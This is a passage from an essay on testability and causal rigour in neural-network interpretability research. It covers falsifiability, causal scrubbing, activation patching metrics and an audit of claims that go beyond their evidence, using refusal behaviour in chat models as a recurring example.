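Some writers apply the same three terms to the network's own reasoning. In *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks*, AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022) hold that current networks mainly reason inductively, acquiring rules from training examples and then associating new inputs with what they have learned. In their view, a network could also reason abductively by using explanations to reach its decision. For example, it might classify a pink bird as a spoonbill because the bird lacks a flamingo's S-shaped neck. Lim and colleagues built a network along these lines to diagnose heart conditions from sound. It generates several possible shapes for a heart murmur, evaluates how well each fits the recording and uses the result in its diagnosis.

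These claims are about what happens inside a network and don't depend on how a researcher arrived at them. Nanda and colleagues reasoned abductively about a network that added numbers. Someone could also use deduction to show that a network compares hypotheses.

Floridi and colleagues deny that language models perform abduction. They accept that these models choose the better explanation for a story at close to human level, but attribute this to training on texts in which people reason abductively. On their account, a model that has learned to predict the next token from statistical associations produces text that looks like abduction but does not test any hypothesis.

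Neither a model's performance nor its training objective can settle whether it reasons abductively. The Clock and the Pizza give the same answers by different methods, and Nanda's network came to represent numbers as sines and cosines although its training rewarded only correct sums. "This model reasons abductively" and "this model only reproduces patterns from its training texts" are both interpretations. To choose between them, researchers would need evidence from inside the model and some agreement on what abduction would look like there.

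## What makes an interpretation testable?

Rizzo and colleagues' first criterion is that an interpretation be testable. Testable differs from falsifiable and verified, though writers often treat the three as synonyms. An interpretation is *testable* if it has consequences that an available procedure can check. It is *falsifiable* if it rules out some possible result. It is *verified*, at least provisionally, once it has passed the check.

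A claim can be falsifiable before anyone knows how to test it. Some neurons in image classifiers are *class-selective*, meaning they respond much more strongly to some classes of image than to others. A network that performed well without such neurons would refute the claim that networks need them to perform well. Switching off the selective neurons in a trained network doesn't produce such a network, because training has adjusted everything else to work with them. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) describe another study in which they avoided this problem by penalising class selectivity during training, so that the networks never came to depend on it. They found that selectivity was largely unnecessary and that reducing it sometimes improved performance.

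Other claims are testable in only one direction. For example, a search could confirm that a certain layer determines a model's answer on at least one text, but no search of realistic length could refute this, because there are always more texts to try.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make falsifiability one of the four requirements that define their field. They call an explanation falsifiable if it yields testable predictions, which merges two of the terms above. They need the other three requirements because falsifiability alone is too weak. For example, someone could sort a network's inputs into clusters and predict the same output for every input in a cluster. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count this as falsifiable because the predictions may be wrong, but it doesn't explain how the network gets from input to output.

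### Popper's criterion and its difficulties

The demand for falsifiability comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. A general claim covers more cases than anyone can examine, so favourable cases never prove it, but an unfavourable one can refute it. For example, a German sentence that reliably activates a neuron refutes the claim that the neuron responds only to French text, even if a thousand French sentences also activate it. Popper used this asymmetry to separate science from pseudo-science. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) explains that, on Popper's account, a theory is falsified by a reproducible effect that contradicts one of its consequences.

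Interpretations of networks are usually approximate, which makes Popper's criterion hard to apply. Nanda and colleagues' formula for modular addition explained 95% of the variance in their network's output scores, but the criterion doesn't specify whether 85% would have refuted the formula. Boge and Mosig mention the arbitrariness of such thresholds as one reason not to simply adopt Popper's account.

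The French physicist Pierre Duhem raised a more general objection, which the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended. A hypothesis implies an experimental result only in combination with auxiliary assumptions, such as those about how the instruments work. If hypothesis H and assumption A together imply a result that does not occur, it follows only that at least one of them is false, so someone attached to H can always reject A instead.

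Radford and co-authors found a single neuron that responded to sentiment in a network trained to predict text. If the network relied on this neuron to recognise sentiment, switching it off should have made the network much worse at doing so. Donnelly and Roegiest tried this, and according to Leavitt and Morcos the network could still detect and label sentiment almost as well as before. But the prediction assumed that no other neuron carried the same information. If others did, the network may have normally used the "sentiment neuron" and still been able to recognise sentiment without it.

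Sometimes a correct interpretation fails a test because of the method of measurement. For example, a network with three modules might be trained with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero so that the network doesn't come to depend too heavily on any of them. The network normally uses modules 1 and 2, but when module 2 outputs zero, it uses module 3 as a backup. A researcher who correctly believes that module 2 matters sets its output to zero, sees no drop in performance because module 3 has taken over, and abandons the belief. If the researcher had instead replaced module 2's output with its output on a different input, the network would have used this misleading value and performed worse.

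A faulty method can also make a false interpretation look right. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) summarises work by Makelov and co-authors showing that patching part of an activation can change a model's behaviour by switching on a dormant pathway rather than the one that normally carries the feature.

The Duhem-Quine objection is weaker in the study of neural networks than in most sciences. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, observations of a network are exact and experiments on it are perfectly repeatable, so a researcher can rerun the same network on the same inputs and change only the suspect assumption. An excuse such as "other neurons took over" can also be tested, because if it is true, switching off those neurons as well should impair the network. Amjad and co-authors ran an experiment of this kind and found that selective neurons seemed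 no more important than the rest when neurons were removed one at a time, but selectivity appeared mildly beneficial when many were removed together.

Assumptions built into an instrument are harder to isolate. Using a sparse autoencoder means assuming that each feature is rarely active and that activations are weighted sums of features. When a prediction about one of these features fails, the feature's label may be wrong, or the network may not have features of that kind.

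### Four versions of one claim

Falsifiability comes in degrees, as Leavitt and Morcos show by improving a single claim in stages. They start with the claim that feature-selective neurons (those that respond to a particular feature, such as curves) are the "foundation" of how deep networks function. They call this version very weak. Nobody could refute it, because "foundation" is not defined.

The weak version adds the prediction that if feature selectivity is important, we should find feature-selective neurons. A network without any would refute this. But some neurons may be selective by chance, and the prediction includes no estimate of how many to expect. Selective neurons could also exist without contributing anything to the network.

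The average version adds a causal term and names an experiment. If selectivity is *necessary* for the highest accuracy on test data, then ablating selective neurons should lower that accuracy. The experiment could refute the claim, but it is still not a strong test, because a network may lose some accuracy whichever neurons are removed.

The strong version makes the prediction more specific and adds a rival hypothesis. Ablating curve-selective neurons should reduce accuracy on images that contain curves, such as those of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. The rival hypothesis is that the network represents curves by a pattern of activity across many neurons, in which case removing the pattern should do more damage than removing single neurons. The experiment can favour either hypothesis, and the test would be hard to pass by accident.

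The strong version does not distinguish what is necessary from what is sufficient, although Leavitt and Morcos say it does. Both of its experiments remove something, and removal shows only what a network needs. They acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that ablating single neurons cannot establish sufficiency. The comparison with the rival also needs care because a pattern across many neurons may contain more activity than one neuron, so removing it could do more damage for that reason alone.

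The results so far suggest that such claims should also name the type of network. In work that Leavitt and Morcos review, Morcos and co-authors found that highly selective neurons were no more important than others, but Dalvi and co-authors found that ablating neurons selective for linguistic features in language models did more damage than ablating less selective ones. The weak version would have passed in both cases, because both kinds of network contain selective neurons.

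The word "represents" is as vague as "foundation", but Ayonrinde and Jaburi make it more precise by adopting three conditions from Jacqueline Harding. For example, a researcher might interpret certain activations in a language model as representing whether the subject of a sentence is plural.

- *Information*: a probe can read from the activations whether the subject is plural.
- *Use*: removing this information makes the model worse at its task, for instance at choosing between "bark" and "barks".
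- *Misrepresentation*: patching in the activations from a sentence about dogs makes the model more likely to treat a single dog as plural.

To meet the last condition, researchers insert the supposed representation and check whether the expected behaviour follows. Leavitt and Morcos's strong version does not include this kind of experiment.

### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Lawrence Chan and co-authors introduced *causal scrubbing*, a general procedure for deriving a prediction from an interpretation and testing it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) gives the formal version, in which a hypothesis has three parts, (G, I, c). G is a diagram of the network's calculations, I is a diagram of the simpler calculation that supposedly explains the network's behaviour, and c matches the steps in I to parts of G.

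An interpretation of which parts of a network matter and what they detect determines which activations should be interchangeable. If a part is irrelevant, replacing its activation with its activation on any other input should not affect performance. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the example of a part that detects only whether the input is even. Its activation on one even input should be interchangeable with its activation on any other even input. The researcher makes these swaps at random throughout the network and measures whether performance stays the same.

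Imagine a network that receives a whole number from 0 to 99 and answers "yes" if the number is even and greater than 50. A researcher proposes that module A detects even numbers, module B detects numbers greater than 50, and module C does nothing. To scrub the network on the input 64, the researcher replaces A's activation with the one it has on a random even number, say 18, B's with the one it has on a random number above 50, say 77, and C's with the one it has on any random number, say 31. If the interpretation is correct, the network should still answer "yes".

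Now suppose A really responds only to numbers ending in 0, 2 or 4, while C responds to those ending in 6 or 8. The original network never makes a mistake, so its answers don't reveal the error in the interpretation. But A is inactive on 18 and C is inactive on 31, so the scrubbed network classifies 64 as odd. Over many random swaps, A is inactive for an even input with probability 2/5 and C with probability 4/5. The scrubbed network therefore misclassifies 32% of even numbers, as well as 20% of odd numbers.

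One can express the result as a percentage of loss recovered:

(L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random) × 100%

Here L_model is the loss of the original network, L_scrubbed is its loss after the swaps, and L_random is its loss after shuffling the outputs so that they no longer match their inputs. If these are 1, 2 and 5, the interpretation recovers 75%. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) explains that a large rise in loss indicates that the hypothesis is incomplete or incorrect.

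*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a simpler procedure that intervenes only on the parts the hypothesis leaves out. This tests whether those parts are irrelevant, but not whether the remaining parts do what the researcher thinks. If C did nothing, an interpretation that reversed the roles of A and B would still pass. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes full causal scrubbing as intervening on every connection in the network, which would reveal the mistake. On the input 64, for example, B's activation would be replaced with its activation on a random even number, and if that number were 18, the answer would wrongly change to "no".

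Even when carried out in full, causal scrubbing is fairly lenient, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* ranks it as the most permissive of three methods. The strictest, full causal abstraction, requires interventions on the network to correspond systematically to interventions on the simpler calculation. An intermediate method checks this correspondence only one step beyond each intervention. Causal scrubbing measures overall performance, so swaps that improve performance on some inputs can hide swaps that reduce it on others.

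A test can also fail to distinguish features that occur together, as *Unboxing the Black Box* warns. If every even number in the test set ended in 0, a module that detected a final 0 would give the same results as one that detected even numbers.

An interpretation can also pass because it claims very little. If a researcher proposes that every module depends on every detail of the input, then no two inputs are interchangeable, the procedure makes no swaps, and performance stays the same. Counting the swaps an interpretation allows is a way to apply Popper's point, because the more swaps it allows, the more results it rules out. A recovery of 90% with many kinds of swap may therefore be better support than 100% with hardly any.

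### Why explanations need tests from outside the data

Boge and Mosig ask how a neural network can help scientists understand the world. A network that predicts well may have picked up on something real in its data, and methods for explaining AI can help researchers find out what. They argue that these methods yield scientific understanding only if the explanations they produce are testable.

The argument starts with why explanations are useful. James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cured scurvy, and the British navy introduced a daily lemon ration for all sailors in 1797. But the remedy kept failing for more than a century because people boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes. The discovery of vitamin C explained these failures and led to cheap synthetic supplies. The correct explanation gave people more control over scurvy than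 just knowing that lemons cured it, and a wrong one could have led to harmful treatments.

Researchers have to combine the output of an explanation method, such as a map of highlighted pixels, with background knowledge before it explains anything about the world. With enough ingenuity, they can find a story to fit almost any map. Boge and Mosig compare this with the "just so stories" that Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised in evolutionary biology, where someone could always invent a use for any animal trait. To avoid this, a hypothesis must be precise enough for researchers to state the conditions under which they would reject it.

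Boge and Mosig replace Popper's all-or-nothing refutation with a competition between hypotheses. They use a measure of how well a hypothesis h explains a new observation e, which, leaving out background knowledge, is

[P(h given e) − P(h given not-e)] / [P(h given e) + P(h given not-e)]

The score for how well a hypothesis h explains evidence e ranges from −1, where h perfectly explains the absence of e, to 1, where h perfectly explains e. Suppose that h and a single rival are equally likely at the start. If e has a probability of 0.8 under h and 0.2 under the rival, then h has a probability of 0.8 if e occurs and 0.2 if it doesn't, which gives a score of 0.6. If e has a probability of 0.8 under both hypotheses, observing e doesn't change the probability of h, and the score is 0. An experiment is therefore more useful the more the hypotheses' predictions differ. For example, Robert Brown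 studied the jittering of pollen grains in water, then found that lifeless particles jittered too. A vital force could explain the motion of the pollen, but not that of the lifeless particles.

Schuhmacher and co-authors applied this idea to a network that classified images of tissue as cancerous or healthy. They proposed that the regions highlighted in maps of the network's activations contained tumour. Boge and Mosig suggest a rival hypothesis, that the network was responding to bright pixels. Looking at the same image again would have done little to tell these hypotheses apart, so Schuhmacher and co-authors stained the tissue itself to show where the tumour was. The results agreed with the maps.

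As Boge and Mosig acknowledge, this taught the researchers about the network rather than about cancer. It also leaves some doubt about the network, because the stain only locates the tumour. If tumour cells also happen to be brighter, a network that responds only to brightness would highlight the same regions. Changing the image's brightness and checking whether the classification changes would be a more direct test.

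In another case, Wagner and co-authors trained a network to recognise tumours with a particular defect in DNA repair, and a map showed that the network used regions rich in mucus. Medical researchers had already linked such regions to the defect. Boge and Mosig point out that this knowledge made the map intelligible, so the map's agreement with it could not also be a new test of the mechanism.

In a clearer test from pharmacology, Feldmann and Bajorath examined whether drug compounds that act on two targets in the body share some general structural feature. If they did, a classifier trained to recognise such compounds for one pair of targets should also work for another pair. The hypothesis failed because the classifier typically did no better than guessing on another pair. This suggested that any such features are specific to particular pairs, which a later study investigated.

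### Rating four methods

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, apply similar standards to whole families of methods. They want interpretability to reveal faults that ordinary performance tests miss, and argue that it can do so only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if targeted tests or interventions could disprove it. A method is reproducible if it finds the same mechanisms across runs and under small disturbances. An interpretation is predictive if it specifies what should happen under new conditions.

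| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Lee and colleagues make a good case that sparse autoencoders are not reproducible. Kissane and co-authors found a feature for refusing requests when they trained an autoencoder on activations from chats, but it failed to generalise to ordinary web text. Lee and colleagues also cite Paulo and Belrose for the point that features depend on the training data. According to that paper's title, even autoencoders trained on the *same* data learn different features, which is a worse problem.

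Their reasons for doubting that sparse autoencoders are falsifiable are weaker. They observe that increasing or decreasing a feature often fails to have the expected effect, or affects other behaviour as well. But a failed prediction shows that the claim was falsifiable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate these explanations as falsifiable, but worry that the explanations may be too easy to adjust. Some features hardly influence the model's output, so researchers can alter them almost freely, and they can always make the autoencoder larger and look for a better feature. This seems the best reason for a "maybe", because no test can refute a claim that researchers can repair after every failure.

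A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that experts have chosen, such as bone spurs in a knee X-ray, and then uses those predictions to reach its answer. An expert can correct a concept and see whether the answer changes. Koh and co-authors found that such corrections significantly improved the assessment of knee arthritis. This supports the "yes" for falsifiability. The "no" for predictiveness is puzzling, since these models are built to show what would happen if a concept were different. Lee and colleagues say that the concepts are difficult to transfer to other tasks, but a prediction can be definite even if it applies to only one task.

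They give almost no reasons for their ratings of attention, and none for those of probing. For attention, they cite Leavitt and Morcos's criticism of pictures that help people form intuitions but don't express a claim. That criticism is fair for a picture, but "the words with the highest attention weights matter most to the output" is a claim, and researchers have tested it. Probing also supports different kinds of claims. A probe's accuracy is direct evidence of whether activations contain some information, but not of whether the network uses it.

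Lee and colleagues rate the falsifiability of methods, but falsifiability is a property of claims. A researcher can use the same attention weights to support a precise prediction or a vague impression. The ratings make more sense as a judgement of how researchers typically use each method, but supporting that judgement would require a survey of actual studies.

Their emphasis on prediction is more convincing, as one of their examples shows. They imagine a system that translates from English to Spanish and has to choose a gender for "the doctor". In its training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. One neuron is active whenever the system chooses the masculine form. The neuron might detect doctors, which would make the system biased, or men, which would not. We can't tell which interpretation is right from sentences like those in the training data, but the two make different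 predictions about a sentence that mentions a female doctor.

### Does every study need a hypothesis?

Some researchers would object that demanding hypotheses too early might discourage the exploration of a network needed to propose a mechanism. The discovery of the Clock algorithm supports this objection, since it began when Lieberum noticed an unexpected periodic pattern.

Leavitt and Morcos largely agree. They regard intuition as an indispensable first step and say a method can be valuable for suggesting a hypothesis that other methods then test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a remark that every science begins with "a guy who's just cataloguing rocks", but add that somebody eventually has to build a theory. They compare listing all the features in a model to naming all the beetles in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact.

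Researchers doing exploratory work therefore don't need a hypothesis, but they should not present their results as a test of one. The observations that suggested an interpretation will agree with it, as with the mucus-rich tumours. Researchers who find a pattern in one set of texts can report it as a pattern, but they should use other texts or an intervention to test their interpretation of it.

### Claims that mathematics can settle

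Experiments are unnecessary when a claim about a network follows from its weights. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, give the example of a part of a model that calculates the contribution of a patient's age to a risk:

f(age) = β₁(age − 50)² + β₀

The interpretation is that the term β₁(age − 50)² produces a U-shaped risk curve with its lowest point at age 50. The term's derivative, 2β₁(age − 50), is zero at 50, and its second derivative is 2β₁. This proves the interpretation whenever β₁ is positive, so no experiment could make it more certain.

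This is a good objection to equating tests with experiments, but not to requiring testability. The claim still rules something out. If β₁ were negative, the curve would be an upside-down U, and the same derivation would reveal the mistake. Merry and colleagues accordingly ask for claims to be *verifiable*, meaning that the intended audience accepts some method of checking them as adequate. Proof and experiment both qualify. Relying on the audience is a weakness, though, because an audience might accept a poor method. Someone who trusted attention maps unconditionally could count any claim based on them as verifiable.

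Proof is also hard to extend to a whole model. The derivation describes one part of the model and doesn't show whether the model adds the result to other risks or multiplies it by them. Merry and colleagues require a separate explanation for each such combination. They managed this for a 12-predictor model of heart disease risk that doctors use in New Zealand. In a densely connected neural network, even finding the parts that need explaining is hard. A network with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and one output has 336 connections, and therefore 2³³⁶ (about 10¹⁰¹) possible subsets of them. For larger networks, Merry and colleagues recommend experiments such as ablation, which can show that a claim agrees with the observed behaviour but not that it must always hold.

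Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe *compact proofs*, a method that Gross and co-authors developed for assessing interpretations of whole networks. The researcher uses an interpretation to prove that the network's accuracy is at least a certain value. Running the network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy, but that proof is extremely long. A good interpretation allows shortcuts that make the proof shorter while keeping the guarantee close to the true accuracy. If the interpretation misses something important, the guarantee becomes weak or the proof becomes long, so the interpretation can fail the test even though the proof itself is pure deduction. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models with this method.

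### Is it enough for an interpretation to be useful?

In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for a "pragmatic" approach to interpretability, in which researchers judge work by its progress on concrete problems rather than by how completely it reverse-engineers a network. On this view, if a feature helps engineers detect or prevent harmful behaviour, it may not matter much whether the feature's label accurately describes what the network does.

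Claims of usefulness are often easy to test, which is an important advantage of this position. The claim "Monitoring this feature catches more harmful requests than the existing filter" is falsifiable, and it includes a comparison that many claims about mechanisms lack. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include such tests in their own framework by treating usefulness on a practical task as one form of fruitfulness (success in predicting new observations).

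Accurate knowledge of a mechanism isn't necessarily useful either. Hase and co-authors (also discussed in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*) examined a method that locates where a language model stores a fact. The location it gave did not predict which layer was best to edit to change the fact.

But a test of usefulness supports only the specific claim that was tested. The lemon ration was useful, but the navy could not learn from its success that boiling the juice would ruin it. An engineer might find that the refusal feature Kissane and co-authors found using chats works well as a monitor for chats. That would be a good reason to use it there, but not to expect it to work on web text, where it failed to generalise, or to conclude that the model uses the feature to decide when to refuse.

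## What are the independent and dependent variables of an interpretation?

Rizzo and colleagues' second criterion is that an interpretation should clearly define its independent and dependent variables. "This part of the model handles refusal" defines neither, because it doesn't specify what to do to the part or what should then happen to the model's replies. To turn it into a claim that an experiment could refute, a researcher has to answer six questions. The table below gives invented answers for a chat model that refuses harmful requests. The "direction" in the table is a particular weighted combination of the numbers in an activation.

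| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What does the researcher change? | The activation of layer 12 along one direction, v |
| How? | By replacing its value with the average value for harmless requests |
| On which inputs? | 500 harmful requests in English that the model normally refuses |
| What does the researcher measure? | The share of replies that are refusals |
| What stays fixed? | The prompts, the weights and the rest of layer 12 (later layers recompute their activations) |
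| Which result would refute the claim? | The share falls by less than 30 percentage points, or falls just as far after an equally large change along a random direction |

The completed claim is much narrower than the original. It concerns English requests only, and another layer might affect refusal just as strongly.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a network as a causal model, with one equation for each step:

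H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

Here X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are activations and Y is the output. An intervention changes one or more of these equations. Setting a neuron in H₂ to zero is one intervention, and patching in its activation from another input is a different one. Since nothing inside the network is random, specifying the input and the intervention exactly defines the run completely.

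The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* distinguishes hard interventions, which cut a variable off from its usual causes, from soft ones, which add an outside influence and leave those causes in place. Giving randomly chosen people extra money on top of their earnings is a soft intervention on income. In a network, overwriting an activation is a hard intervention. Adding a fixed amount to it, which researchers call *steering*, is soft because the activation still varies with the prompt. If v differs between mildly harmful and very harmful requests, steering preserves that difference, but overwriting v removes it.

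### Removing a word

Even "remove this word and see what changes" can describe several experiments. Suppose an attention layer combines two tokens, A and B. To keep the arithmetic simple, each token contributes a single number, its value, instead of a long list. A has an attention weight of 0.7 and a value of 0.1. B has a weight of 0.3 and a value of 2.0. The output is

0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.67

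A researcher who removes A can either leave B's weight at 0.3, which gives an output of 0.60, or rescale it to 1 so that the weights still add up to 1, which gives an output of 2.0.

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Value | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Change in output after removal, without rescaling | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Change in output after removal, with rescaling | 1.33 | 0.57 |

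B is more important without rescaling, and A is more important with it. Both calculations are correct, because "importance" has no definite meaning here until the researcher chooses an intervention. The experiment without rescaling measures how much of the sum a token supplied, while the one with rescaling measures how much the output would change if the layer had to take all its information from the other token.

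The ranking reverses because the size of the change depends on how far a token's value is from zero without rescaling, and how far it is from the output with rescaling. For a token with weight α and value v, and an output o, removal without rescaling changes the output by αv. Removal with rescaling changes it by α(v − o)/(1 − α), ignoring the sign. If 10 is added to both values, the changes without rescaling become 7.07 for A and 3.60 for B, so the ranking reverses again. The changes with rescaling are still 1.33 and 0.57.

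If later layers respond only to differences from a usual level, the extra 10 has no effect on the network, and a measure of importance should ignore it too. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note that an activation of zero has no special meaning. They therefore consider ablating an activation by replacing it with an average slightly more principled than setting it to zero, and they usually prefer patching to both.

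Rescaling has the advantage of keeping the sum of the attention weights at 1, as it always is in an ordinary attention layer. Leaving B's weight at 0.3 puts the layer in a state that no text could produce. But rescaling still differs from deleting the word from the text, which would make the network compute new attention weights and new values. Anyone testing whether attention weights measure importance has to choose among these experiments first.

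### What the inputs vary and what they hold fixed

In activation patching, the choice of the two inputs largely determines the independent variable. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching in activations from an Italian version of the prompt would show where the model represents the language, while patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" would show where it processes the landmark. Comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" would show which part of the model determines the kind of fact to retrieve. The researcher could overwrite the same component in all three experiments, but the independent variable would be different in each.

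The experiment can't detect components that process what the two prompts have in common, because that stays fixed. Swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of" can identify components that distinguish the two politicians, but it will miss any component that prepares the model to name a country, because both answers are countries.

This is a practical problem for claims about refusal. A request for help building a bomb and a request for a cake recipe differ in harmfulness, but also in topic and vocabulary, and a component that affects the result might respond to any of these. "How do I kill my neighbour?" and "How do I kill a frozen program?" make a better pair because both contain the word "kill", although they still differ in topic. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow contrasts like this for exploring what a component does, and a wide range of prompts that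 varies everything a circuit is supposed to handle for confirming the whole circuit.

The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Suppose a model refuses only if component A detects a dangerous topic *and* component B detects a request for instructions. Patching A's activation from a harmful prompt into a harmless one doesn't cause a refusal, because B is still inactive, but patching A's activation from the harmless prompt into the harmful one stops the refusal. If the model instead refuses whenever A *or* B is active, activating A in a harmless prompt causes a refusal, but deactivating it in a prompt where B is also active changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore distinguish patches that show what is sufficient to restore a behaviour from patches that show what is necessary to maintain it, and the claim "A matters for refusal" could mean that A is sufficient or that it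 is necessary.

### Measuring the output

A language model gives each possible next token k a raw score z_k, known as a *logit*, and converts the logits into probabilities:

P(k) = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) defines the effect of a patch by comparing three runs. The clean run uses a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the corrupted run uses "The Colosseum is in". The patched run uses the corrupted prompt but restores one activation from the clean run. Suppose the model can choose only among Paris, Rome and London, with the following logits.

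| Run | Paris | Rome | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Patched | 3 | 4 | 0 |

Four common dependent variables give four different values for how much of the original behaviour the patch has restored. The last column shows how much of the gap between the corrupted run and the clean run the patch closes.

| Dependent variable | Formula | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Gap closed |
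|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | P(Paris) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Logit difference | z_Paris − z_Rome | 3 | −3 | −1 | 33% |
| KL divergence | Σₖ P_clean(k) × ln[P_clean(k) / P(k)] | 0 | 2.70 | 1.07 | 60% |
| Accuracy | Share of prompts on which Paris has the highest logit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a run's whole set of probabilities is from the clean run's. Zhang and Nanda report the logit difference as a share of the gap, as in the table, but they report probability and KL divergence as differences between the corrupted and patched runs, which here would be 0.22 and 1.63. A paper that says only that a patch "restored 60% of performance" therefore leaves out the metric, which is needed to interpret the figure.

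Each measure can mislead in its own way:

- Probability depends heavily on the starting point. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit might raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.
- A logit difference can rise because the model has got better at the right answer or because it has got worse at the wrong one. A patch that simply damages the model can therefore look helpful.
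- KL divergence registers every change in the output, including changes that have nothing to do with the task.
- Accuracy ignores any change that doesn't alter the top answer. If several components each push the model towards Paris, all the credit may go to the one that happens to tip it over the threshold.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several measures, and they trust the logit difference most when the results differ. Accuracy is better suited to confirming that a complete circuit can do the task. Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of measure can change which components researchers identify.

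The dependent variable can be an output, the activation of a particular neuron, or a component's attention to a certain word. A convenient measure of refusal would be the difference between the logits of "Sorry" and "Sure" as the first word of the reply. But a model might begin with "Sure" and then decline, or apologise and then comply. Classifying complete replies takes more work but better matches what people mean by refusal.

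### Association, intervention and counterfactual

A claim can define all its variables and still go beyond the experiment that supports it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should prevent this by stating their claims in the language of causal inference, specifying three things. The *estimand* is the exact quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it perfectly. In the refusal example, it is the average fall in the share of refusals. The *intervention class* is the set of changes that the claim covers, such as replacing activations in layer 12. The *equivalence class* is the set of hypotheses that the available experiments can't tell apart.

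They combine this with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of question, in which each rung requires stronger evidence than the one below. In their refusal example, h is the activation at some layer, h̃ is a replacement for it, and y is whether the model refuses. The notation do(h := h̃) means the researcher sets the activation to h̃ instead of waiting for a prompt that produces it.

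| Rung | Question | Formal version | A positive result supports | It does not support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusal? | Is p(y given h) different from p(y)? | "Refusal can be decoded from this layer" | "The model represents refusal here" |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | How does p(y given do(h := h̃)) compare with p(y)? | "Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions" | "This is *the* refusal mechanism" |
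| Counterfactual | The model complied with a harmful prompt x₀. What change would have made it refuse? | For which h̃ would the output on x₀ have been a refusal? | "This change would have caused a refusal on this prompt" | "The same change would work on other prompts" |

The first two rungs can give different results. For example, information about violent words may reach layer 12 but affect the output only by another route. A probe on layer 12 will then predict refusals accurately, but replacing the activations there won't affect refusal.

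A researcher can test a counterfactual claim about activations by running the network again on x₀ with only h changed, whereas a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same time. If the output is sampled at random, the researcher also has to repeat the same random choices. Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision", which seems too pessimistic for claims about activations. Counterfactuals about concepts are much harder to test. To answer "Would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?", the researcher has to know which activations amount to recognising harm, and what else should stay the same when they change.

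Joshi and colleagues explain equivalence classes with the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up reveals no difference, so "the left one is magnetised" and "the right one is magnetised" remain equivalent until someone tests the filings with a magnet. Similarly, if the honest texts in a dataset are also more formal, the labels "honesty" and "formality" may fit a feature equally well, like "doctor" and "man" in the translation example.

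The purpose determines how small the equivalence class has to be. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may require only finding the group of directions that together carry a concept. Editing a single fact requires identifying the individual elements within such a group.

### How often the wording exceeds the evidence

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot audit of how researchers describe their results. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026, and gave each claim two ratings on the ladder, one for its method and one for its wording. Probing was on the lowest rung, and patching or ablation on the middle one. For wording, "correlates with" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "stores" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. A claim had a gap if its wording was on a higher rung than its method.

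Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, made the main set of ratings under human oversight. One claim had no method rating. Of the other 185, 99 had a gap (53.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%). The gap was one rung for 76 claims and two rungs for 23. A typical two-rung gap was a probing result described with the word "encodes". Gaps were about as common in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space doesn't explain them.

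These figures describe how a reader could understand the papers' wording, not what the researchers meant or whether their findings were right. "May encode" received the same rating as "encodes", and a paper with "the circuit" in its abstract got no credit for mentioning other possible circuits later. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the audit as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy. One paper with gaps, which they don't name, reported a result that several groups have replicated.

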